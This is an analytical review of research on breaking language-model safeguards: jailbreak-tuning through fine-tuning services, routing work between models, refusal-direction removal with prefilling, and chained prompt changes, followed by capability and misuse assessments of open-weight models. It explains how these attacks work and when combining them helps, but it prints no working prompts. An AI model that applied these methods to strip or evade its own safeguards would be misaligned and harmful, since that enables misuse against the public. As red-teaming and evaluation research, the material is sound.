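Jailbreak-tuning differs from a chain of ready-made attacks because the training fits the weights to the prompt. The researchers compared jailbreaks on untouched models, harmful fine-tuning alone, harmful fine-tuning followed by a jailbreak the model hadn't trained on, and jailbreak-tuning. The jailbreaks generally did little to untouched models. Adding one after ordinary harmful fine-tuning had only part of the effect of jailbreak-tuning, so a large part of that effect came from training on the jailbreak and not just from using it afterwards.

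The most effective jailbreaks put the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to refuse. Jailbreak-tuning with these came close to the maximum harmfulness score on nearly every model. This score, like TamperBench's, doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

Murphy and colleagues don't fully know why the method works so well. One clue is that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in training, although few of those tested worked well as plain prompts. But the added text doesn't have to be a jailbreak. When they added an innocent instruction about writing style to the harmful examples, GPT-4o's harmfulness score rose from about 0.35 to at least 0.7. Perhaps any consistent cue helps the model learn when to comply, especially if harmless examples surround the harmful ones, but such cues had inconsistent effects on the Llama and Qwen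 models.

Jailbreak-tuning doesn't require the weights. The researchers used it on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through commercial fine-tuning services, even though the services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models screened the training data. Fewer people could now repeat the attack on OpenAI's service, but attackers can still use it on any open-weight model they can afford to train.

Combining jailbreaks with harmful fine-tuning may matter most to attackers who don't have the weights, because on a hosted service they have to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on Llama and Qwen models, the strongest jailbreaks made the biggest difference when harmful data or training was limited. With enough of both, all the attacks became about equally harmful. Someone with the weights can train on only harmful examples, as Hossain and colleagues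 did. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack in their tests, but its average score was only 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning.

### Routing between models

Routing exploits the fact that many harmful tasks combine difficult, harmless work with easy, harmful work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes the attack as a series of turns. At each turn, the attacker reads all the models' outputs so far, then chooses a model and a prompt. The attack succeeds if an output meets the harmful goal within a set number of turns. A strong hosted model does the difficult part and never receives a request it should refuse, so making it more resistant to jailbreaks doesn't help.

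They tested this on 300 tasks that asked for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2% of tasks. Together they succeeded on 43%. Llama 2 70B reached only 3% when it did both halves of the work as separate steps, so most of the gain came from using two models rather than from splitting the task. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which rose from 24% to 50% when combined with Claude 3 Opus.

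All of these models are now far out of date. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) paired newer open-weight models with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on biology questions. Adding the hosted model raised scores by between 0 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-235B scored 0.73 both by itself and with GPT-5, while Llama 3.1 405B went from 0.34 to 0.81 with Gemini 2.5. The study attributes Llama's low starting score partly to refusals. An attacker who had removed those refusals would probably gain less from the hosted model.

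The gains were also generally smaller than for a much weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This suggests that routing to a hosted model becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up. Jones and colleagues had expected this kind of misuse to grow as both models improved. It could still grow in absolute terms, but a smaller share would depend on the hosted model.

An attacker can also train a model on a hosted model's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open-weight model on answers from a safeguarded one, after which the attack needed only the open-weight model. Providers have reason to restrict this training, known as distillation, because it also helps competitors. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one restriction. On Claude Fable 5.2, API customers can no longer edit the earlier conversation around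 Claude's recorded reasoning. They can still save ordinary answers to harmless questions.

Kuo and colleagues note that someone with the weights can route requests between an intact and an altered copy of the same model. This is useful when an attack damages the model's general ability. The researchers measured how closely models' answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers. Removing the refusal direction lowered the TAR model's score from 28.9 to 21.6 but raised the SEAM model's from 31.3 to 35.1, so an attacker would have more reason to keep an intact copy of the TAR model for ordinary work. An attacker who subtracts the refusal direction at run time instead of editing the weights needs only one copy, because they can switch the change on and off between requests.

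Struppek and colleagues used a similar division of labour in their research. They used a model with its refusals removed to write most of the prefills for harmful requests. Such models often failed to write usable prefills for maths questions, so the researchers used GPT-5 Mini for the harmless tests.

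## When a combined attack beats its parts and when it does not

Whether combining two attacks helps depends on what one compares the combination with. Let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of two attacks on their own, and $c$ the rate when an attacker applies both to the same model. The lenient yardstick is the better of the two parts, $\max(a,b)$. The stricter one is the rate the attacker would get by trying the two attacks separately, if success with one had nothing to do with success with the other:

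$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

If $a = 0.59$ and $b = 0.37$, the first attack leaves 41% of requests unbroken. The second breaks 37% of those, leaving about 26% of all requests unbroken, so the two together break about 74%.

A combination shows synergy if $c$ is above this independence figure and interference if $c$ is below the figure for the better attack alone. If $c$ is between the two, the combination shows redundancy, because the second attack adds less than an unrelated one would, and perhaps nothing.

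Finding that two attacks are redundant doesn't prove that they exploit the same weakness. As with repeated tries, the independence formula overestimates combined success when some requests are harder to break than others, so a result somewhat below its figure is normal. To find out whether the attacks share a weakness, researchers need both attacks' results for each request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes a similar point about defences. Two defences can each fail against a prompt written to beat it even if no single prompt gets past both, so their separate failure rates don't show how often they fail together.

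Another test requires no assumption about independence. Two attacks tried separately can't break more than $a + b$ of the requests. If $c$ is higher than that, some requests broke only because the attacks acted together.

### Direction removal plus prefilling

Kuo and colleagues attacked the same models with direction removal alone, prefilling alone, and both together. The table gives their results for Llama models in percent, and the "predicted" column contains the values given by the independence formula.

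| Benchmark | Model size | Safeguard | Prefilling | Direction removal | Predicted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1B | Ordinary refusal training | 30 | 68 | 78 | 80 |
| BeaverTails | 3B | Ordinary refusal training | 37 | 59 | 74 | 89 |
| BeaverTails | 8B | Ordinary refusal training | 20 | 85 | 88 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | 1B | SEAM | 14 | 38 | 47 | 61 |
| BeaverTails | 3B | SEAM | 20 | 41 | 53 | 80 |
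| BeaverTails | 8B | SEAM | 6 | 73 | 75 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | 1B | TAR | 3 | 16 | 19 | 11 |
| BeaverTails | 3B | TAR | 3 | 22 | 24 | 13 |
| BeaverTails | 8B | TAR | 9 | 26 | 33 | 28 |
| AdvBench | 8B | TAR | 13 | 62 | 67 | 43 |
| HarmBench | 8B | TAR | 27 | 33 | 51 | 38 |

The 3-billion-parameter models show the clearest synergy. On the unprotected model, the combined attack broke 89% of requests, 15 points more than expected if the two attacks worked independently. On the model with SEAM, it broke 80%, although the success rates of the two separate attacks add up to only 61%. If the figures are right, at least 19% of the requests broke only when both attacks were used. The same happened on a small Qwen model with SEAM, where prefilling broke 34% of requests, direction removal 16% and the combination 63%.

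On the 8-billion-parameter models, combining the attacks gained one, zero and two points on BeaverTails. With 500 requests, a rate of 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

Against TAR, adding the prefill often lowered the attack's success rate. The largest drop was on AdvBench, where direction removal alone broke 62% of requests and the combination broke 43%. On a small Gemma model with TAR, the rate fell from 76% to 66%. Kuo and colleagues write that the combined attack has the highest success rate in most cases, which is true but only by a small majority. Including the Qwen and Gemma models, the combination beat the better single attack in 9 of 15 BeaverTails comparisons and beat the independence figure in 7.

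Another case of synergy involves ART, the same paper's defence against direction removal. On the Gemma model with ART, prefilling alone succeeded close to 0% of the time and direction removal alone 49% of the time, but the combination succeeded 67% of the time. Prefilling, almost useless by itself, added 18 points once direction removal had weakened the model. ART also looks less effective against the combined attack, lowering its success rate only from 96% to 67%.

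### How far to trust these figures

The paper gives conflicting rates for direction removal alone against TAR, which on some benchmarks leaves it unclear whether adding the prefill helped. On HarmBench the two figures are 33% and 77%, and the combined rate was 38%, so the prefill either added 5 points or removed 39. On AdvBench the prefill lowered the rate whichever figure is correct, from 62% or 68% to 43%. On BeaverTails, the rate for the 1-billion-parameter TAR model is 16% in one table and 10% in another, and the combined rate was 11%, so the prefill either removed 5 points or added 1.

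For SEAM on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the paper gives three different rates for direction removal, 38%, 23% and 43%, and two for the combination, 61% and 75%. Every version shows synergy, but its size is uncertain, because the combination exceeds the independence figure by 14 points in one table and by 39 in another. The strongest evidence of synergy comes from the 3-billion-parameter models, on which the tables agree.

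The search budget is a more serious problem. Kuo and colleagues made 48, 84 or 96 edited copies of each model, depending on its size, and counted a request as broken by direction removal if any copy answered it. They don't state how many copies the combined attack used. If it used only one, a fairer baseline is the best single edit chosen in advance, which broke 30% of AdvBench requests on the 8-billion-parameter TAR model. The combined attack's 43% would then be a gain of 13 points and slightly above the 39% expected if the two attacks worked independently, so the apparent interference would be mild synergy.

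There is weak evidence that the combined attack used the full search. On the 8-billion-parameter SEAM model, it broke 73% of BeaverTails requests, the same as the full search and well above the 58% for the best single edit. If it did, the combination had more tries than prefilling alone, which used one opening on one model, because it could try the same opening on each edited copy. Those extra tries could account for some of the combination's 39-point gain on the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model. A fair test would give each part as many tries as the combination.

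### Chaining changes to a prompt

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied combinations more systematically, though only for changes to the wording of a request. The researchers took 12 simple changes, such as translating the request, encoding it or setting it in a story, and applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests. A language model rewrote each request twice, and the researchers sent the result to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

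A pair counted as successful on a model if both changes were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either change alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs qualified, depending on the model. Gains on one model often disappeared on another, and no pair reliably did better than its individual changes across all three models.

The order of the changes mattered a great deal. When the first change scrambled the characters of the request, the text was usually unintelligible by the time the second was applied, and most such pairs produced no prompts in which both changes remained intact. Changes to the meaning or framing of a request remained intact much more often.

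A pair of changes can appear to have synergy when it is compared only with its weaker member. Setting the request in a story was by far the strongest single change, succeeding on 47% to 70% of requests, while the average change succeeded on 7% to 15%. Applying the story second greatly improved several weaker changes, but the pairs generally did worse than the story alone, and worse still when the story came first.

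The range of 5% to 14% is only approximate. The researchers discarded about half of the 132 pairs because too few prompts kept both changes, but their formula still divides by all 132, so the share among the pairs they compared was about twice as high. They measured each pair only on prompts where both changes survived, but each single change on all 520 requests, so the two rates don't cover the same requests. They counted any improvement, however small, and among so many comparisons some will come from luck. They also used only the lenient yardstick, and fewer pairs would have beaten the independence figure.

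The study also provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers fixed each chain in advance, never used a model's answers to improve it, and deliberately avoided models with the stronger safeguards of recent releases.

### Where combining helped much more

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported far larger gains in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They disguised requests as a programming task and tried each one 100 times on open-weight models running SAGE, a defence that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single try with the disguise succeeded 4.7% of the time, and trying 100 random respellings of each undisguised request succeeded on 3% of requests. A hundred tries with the disguise succeeded on 67%. The combination succeeded on 22% of requests on a Qwen model and 15% on a Gemma model, where neither part alone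 had reached 2%. By the paper's calculation, the combination's success rate was 9 to 68 times the sum of the separate rates.

The result is less strange than that description suggests, because the disguise gets one try when tested alone and 100 tries in the combination. If each try had a 4.7% chance of success on every request, 100 tries would succeed at least once on 99% of requests.

A follow-up experiment on the Llama model gave every attack 100 tries. With SAGE in place, repeating the plain request succeeded on 7 requests out of 100, and repeating the disguised one succeeded on 67. Paraphrasing the request before disguising it raised the number to 74, but that gain could be due to chance. Against a separate classifier that screens requests, paraphrasing alone succeeded on 52 requests, the disguise alone on 13, and both together on 57, close to the 58 expected if the two worked independently.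 The large gain therefore came from giving a well-chosen disguise many tries, and there is little sign that paraphrasing and the disguise reinforced each other.

The researchers also suggest that repeated tries work so well against SAGE because the model assesses the request and answers it in one piece of text, so every new try gives the assessment another chance to go wrong. When they made the Llama model always pick its most likely next token, the number of broken requests fell from 59 to 16 with SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 without it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the change can also affect how readily the model complies.

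These numbers are too high as a measure of practical danger. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful details, the 67, 22 and 15 broken requests fell to 24, 8 and 1. An attacker who has the weights can also run the model without SAGE, so the experiment is more useful for understanding combined attacks than for estimating what such an attacker gains.

Combinations also do better when someone searches for them. In an early example, *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write new combinations of prompt changes, guided by how well earlier ones had worked. About one in six of its 15,891 combinations had an estimated success rate of at least 40%, although each estimate came from only five requests. The best combinations for one model rarely worked as well on the others.

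*MT-JailBench* combined parts of two jailbreaks, choosing the combination by measurement, and the resulting attack worked on many recent models. With the same budget and judge for all three attacks, it beat one of its sources by more than 20 points on several of these models, including Llama 4 Scout and a small Gemma 4 model.

This is compatible with the poor results for blind chaining. If only 5% of 132 pairs work on a given model, that is still about seven pairs. An attacker needs just one of them, and it only has to work on the model they have downloaded.

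### Why the gains vary

The simplest explanation for a combination adding little or nothing is a ceiling, meaning that one attack already breaks most requests by itself. If direction removal breaks 85% of requests, another attack can add at most 15 points. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows this effect. With no defence, the disguise alone broke 95 requests, and adding paraphrasing raised that to 99. Against the classifier, the same addition raised the number from 13 to 57. A ceiling probably explains the one-point gain on the unprotected 8-billion-parameter Llama. It doesn't explain why SEAM at that size stayed at 73%, unless many of the remaining requests can't produce an answer that the judge would call harmful. It also doesn't explain the TAR results, where most combined rates were far below 100%.

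Two attacks may also add little to each other because they work through the same mechanism. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined how prefilling works, mostly in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The model reads the request before the prefill, so the prefill can't change how the model represents the request. The refusal fails early in the answer. When Kwon added the model's internal harm signal back over the first half of the answer, the model refused 42% of harmful requests, about as many as when the signal covered the whole answer. When Kwon added it over the second half, the model refused only 6%.

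Kwon then stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill. This cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25% even in a model without safety training. Prefilling therefore seems to rely mostly on a model's general tendency to continue a text, while direction removal deletes a signal specific to refusing.

Direction removal may therefore weaken the model's signal to refuse, while prefilling strengthens its pull to continue. Suppose a model refuses when the signal outweighs the pull, and that it refuses some request by a margin of 10. If direction removal reduces the margin by 6 and prefilling reduces it by 5, neither works alone but the combination does. If direction removal reduces it by 12, it works alone and prefilling adds nothing. This would produce synergy when each attack falls a little short and redundancy when one is enough, which is roughly the difference between the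 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas.

Kwon found modest support for such a contest. When the prefill was weakened, the strength of the harm signal partly predicted which of 70 requests the model would still refuse. This explanation has not been tested for the combined attack. A test would need results for each request and measurements inside the edited models.

The effect of direction removal also varies between models in ways that this account doesn't predict. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that direction removal raised attack success substantially on four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters but only marginally on Gemma 3 12B. MMLU scores barely changed on any of these models, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the difference.

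Overlap is easier to see among jailbreaks built from a common set of ingredients. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets aside the ingredients that every jailbreak in the collection uses, then compares the rest to discount near-duplicates. Two equally weighted jailbreaks that share half of their remaining ingredients count as about 1.3 attacks instead of 2. But this measures only how similar the designs are, and two jailbreaks that look different may still exploit the same weakness.

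Combining attacks can also make the model's answer worse. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) tested prompts that mix a harmful request with harmless tasks. These prompts drew out answers that the models had refused to give when asked directly. But with more tasks in the prompt, the answers from several models fulfilled less of the harmful request.

Damage to the model could explain much of the interference with TAR. TAR training had already damaged the 8-billion-parameter Llama's general ability, and direction removal damaged it further. A prefill might push such a model into rambling or changing the subject. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that harm classifiers count garbled and evasive answers as safe. When they compared defences against direction removal, they scored coherence separately and judged each defence by the strongest attack that still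 produced coherent answers. Applying that method to Kuo and colleagues' combined attack would show whether TAR resisted it or the model just stopped making sense.

Bugnot and colleagues tested whether one change erases another by checking each final prompt for traces of both. Their automated checks agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on 266 prompts. Erasure was common and explains many of the failed pairs. Erasure can't explain the TAR results in the same way, because a prefill doesn't restore the edited weights and the edit doesn't alter the prefilled words.

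Finally, some gains and losses may come from the judge. Judges make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others, which distorts a comparison more than an error that affects every attack equally. Zhang and colleagues found that two judges agreed on about 88% of 310,000 responses, but the success rates they gave for disguised requests differed by up to 40 percentage points, and neither judge always gave the higher rate. In *MT-JailBench*, one attack on GPT-5 had a success rate of 71% according to the attack's own judge and 12% when three judges had to agree.

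One example may be the two figures, 26% and 83%, that Kuo and colleagues report for direction removal against the 8-billion-parameter TAR model on BeaverTails. The experiment that gave 83% used a different judge and a held-out set of requests. If the judge caused even a third of the 57-point gap, its effect was as large as the biggest loss from combining the two attacks on AdvBench.

Damaged answers and an unequal search budget seem the most likely explanations for the TAR results, and both are easy to check. The synergy at 3 billion parameters is harder to explain this way, because a damaged model or a smaller budget would have lowered the combined attack's success rate. Extra tries for the prefill could account for some of the synergy.

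### Having to combine and being able to

Interference hurts an attacker who has to use the combination. It doesn't hurt one who can also use each attack separately and keep the best result. In the notation used earlier for pools and chains, that attacker gets

$$\max\big(S_A(r),\, S_B(r),\, S_{B \circ A}(r)\big)$$

which is never lower than any of the three. On AdvBench, an attacker limited to the combination would break 43% of requests on the TAR model. One who could also use direction removal alone would break at least 62%, and more if the combination ever worked on a request that direction removal didn't.

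This requires the attacker to recognise the best result and be able to make the extra tries. Someone who can't judge individual answers can still compare the attacks on practice requests and use whichever does best overall, though that attack may just have been lucky. On a hosted model with a strict query limit, a failed combination uses up a try that could have gone to a simpler attack. Someone with downloaded weights can keep the original file and every edited copy, so a failed combination wastes only time and computing power.

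A developer who tests only the combined attack can therefore overestimate a safeguard, as would happen with TAR if the developer saw only the combined attack's 43% result. Testing only the separate attacks can be just as misleading. On the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, the stronger attack alone broke 41% of requests, while combining the two would have broken 80%.

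## What an attacker gains once the safeguards are gone

Kuo and colleagues combined direction removal with prefilling and got harmful answers to 80% of their requests from the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model. That figure measures compliance, or how often the model did what they asked. An attacker also needs the answers to be competent, meaning that they would work in practice. Even a competent answer adds nothing if the attacker could have got it just as easily from a search engine or another model.

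Suppose an attack raises a model's compliance from 10% to 95%, and 30% of the answers the model gives would work. The attacker's chance of getting a working answer rises from 3% to 28.5%. The attack success rate (ASR) is 95% regardless of what else the attacker could use, but the benefit of the modified model depends on those alternatives. If another downloadable model already gave working answers 25% of the time, switching to the modified one would add only 3.5 percentage points. If nothing else could help at all, it would add the full 28.5 points.

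### Complying without being able to help

In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked Kimi K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32% on a scale that gives credit for partial progress, but it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

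A jailbreak can also get a model to comply while making its answers worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the answers, and jailbreaks often had the same effect on answers to biology questions.

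CAISI measured how detailed an answer was by counting its relevant keywords. It didn't check whether the biology answers were accurate, so a wrong answer with the right keywords could score well. It also didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What tampering costs in ability

Tampering can leave a model less capable, which is why Hossain and colleagues rejected attacks that lowered a model's general score by more than 10%. Direction removal usually lowers it much less. Kuo and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU and on everyday instructions scored against reference answers, before and after one such edit. They also counted how often the unedited models refused harmless instructions.

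| Safeguard | MMLU, before and after the edit | Everyday instructions, before and after | Harmless requests refused before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 68.0 → 67.0 | 31.6 → 34.5 | 0.1% |
| SEAM | 63.0 → 61.5 | 31.3 → 35.1 | 2.6% |
| TAR | 47.4 → 48.4 | 28.9 → 21.6 | 2.4% |

The attacker's edit changed MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points, whereas adding the TAR safeguard had already lowered them by more than 20.

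This drawback affects everyone who uses the protected model, including people who would never ask for anything harmful. They also get more unnecessary refusals. On the 1-billion-parameter model, TAR raised the refusal rate for harmless instructions from 0.5% to 5.4%.

An attacker who breaks TAR still gets a weakened model, because deleting the refusal direction doesn't restore the ability the model lost to TAR. That loss is therefore part of TAR's protection, but a developer could get much the same effect by publishing a weaker model. The loss also only holds back attackers who can't download a comparable model without TAR.

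Kuo and colleagues suggest that an edit harms a model when it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining, and that an attack can improve a model by undoing a disturbance that safety training caused. That could explain the higher instruction scores for the ordinary and SEAM models. But the explanation is vague enough to fit either higher or lower scores, and they didn't test it.

These scores describe one edited copy of each model, chosen in advance. The highest success rates came from combining 96 copies, and Kuo and colleagues don't report those copies' general ability. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it gives little idea of whether an edited model can still carry out a long piece of work.

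### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than one who spends a few dollars deleting the refusal direction.

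The researchers acted as attackers, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods on gpt-oss-120b. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its ability on tests such as graduate-level science questions. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology training included web browsing, specialist questions and laboratory protocols with planted errors. The hacking training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

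The study compared its results with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a skilled jailbreaker could get from the hosted model. Unlike an attack success rate (ASR), this design measures competence and compares it with what attackers already had.

The published gpt-oss scored 0% on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the estimated expert score of 20%, so the refusals had been hiding its ability. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests at least one other open-weight model came close to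 the published gpt-oss.

The hacking training barely helped. gpt-oss had no refusals to remove on these tasks, and its improvement on the hardest challenges was within the margin of error. Every model, including o3, failed all five simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many tries might be practical for someone searching published code in private, but would probably attract attention on someone else's live system.

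OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

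The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they didn't retrain the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their training data were limited, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

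METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI said it had thresholds for biology and chemistry but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

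Newer models have made much of the comparison out of date. In August 2025, none of the models tested could get through a simulated network without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step attack on one, though only once in ten attempts. Although the networks were different, the study's hacking result clearly no longer describes the best open-weight models.

Its biology result is also a poor guide to them. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another of its hosted systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. General ability and biological ability can differ, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is High in biology, but it would be a mistake to assume that it isn't.

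The method is still useful, as long as developers don't look only at marginal risk. A developer who repeated the study today would compare its model with much stronger open-weight models, and might again find that it adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach High this way without any single release making a big difference, and they recommended considering absolute risk as well.

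### How capable open-weight models are now

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of hacking test behind UK AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap between leading open-weight models and the best hosted ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. CAISI's own tests similarly placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

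The other kind of test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months before it.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI's comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, so someone running a model on their own hardware would pay a different amount.

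| Hosted model | Open-weight model | One long run on a network | One short task that both reliably solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $85 against $46 | $15.17 against $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 against $1.19 | $12.50 against $0.28 |

An attacker could buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, and extra runs don't help if they all get stuck in the same place.

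Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's single success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end.

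The remaining gap may come more from a lack of persistence than from a lack of hacking knowledge. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, attributes the gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long operations. Wallace and colleagues had seen similar failures in gpt-oss, which managed its time badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. Removing refusals doesn't fix these problems, so an attacker is more likely to get past them by waiting for the next open-weight model.

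Tampering adds little to what these models will do in hacking, because their safeguards rarely blocked such requests. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Removing refusals probably matters more in biology, where gpt-oss went from refusing nearly everything to beating the expert score on one test.

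For most attackers, the practical gap between open-weight and hosted models is also smaller than the tests suggest. CAISI measured the hacking ability of hosted models with their external safeguards off, but ordinary customers use these models with the safeguards on. A criminal might therefore prefer an open-weight model that is several months behind but never blocks a request.

Both kinds of model have improved since July 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best hosted models. The two estimates of the gap use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown since July.

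Hosted models have passed a much harder test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planned way in. With their hacking safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models got through it in every completed run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they could do the same in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps hosted models have made since April.

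### Confirmed misuse and expected misuse

The best-documented misuse of modified open-weight models involves images. Casper and colleagues write that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The image itself is harmful, so the harm is done once the model generates it, without anyone having to carry out instructions.

Less is confirmed about language models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models that had been fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This confirms that people build such tools, but not how much damage they have done with them. The thousands of published models with their safeguards disabled are weaker evidence of misuse, since people may also want them for research, for writing fiction or to avoid unnecessary refusals.

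Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The screenshots Axios saw are good evidence that attackers were interested in the model and had tried it, but they don't show that anyone used it to break into a real system.

Most other claims about GLM-5.2 are predictions. Security companies told Axios that attackers could run it privately, fine-tune it against particular targets and use it to write phishing emails, instead of buying malicious chatbots from other criminals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects an underground market for renting open-weight models to attackers, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. Both are plausible given what the model can do, but neither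 describes a known attack.

In June 2026, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that attackers' skill in using AI hadn't caught up with their ambitions. The models have improved since then.

The small number of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that misuse is rare, because no provider has records of what happens on an attacker's own computer. An investigator with a phishing email or a piece of malware may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

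### What defenders gain

Defenders can use many of the same abilities, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (SC Media, 2026) reports a claim by Z.ai, the model's developer, that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Finding a flaw protects people only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

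Open weights have advantages for defenders. A company can examine its own code, or investigate a break-in, without sending confidential data to an AI provider, and no provider can withdraw the model halfway through. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, replies in the same article that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

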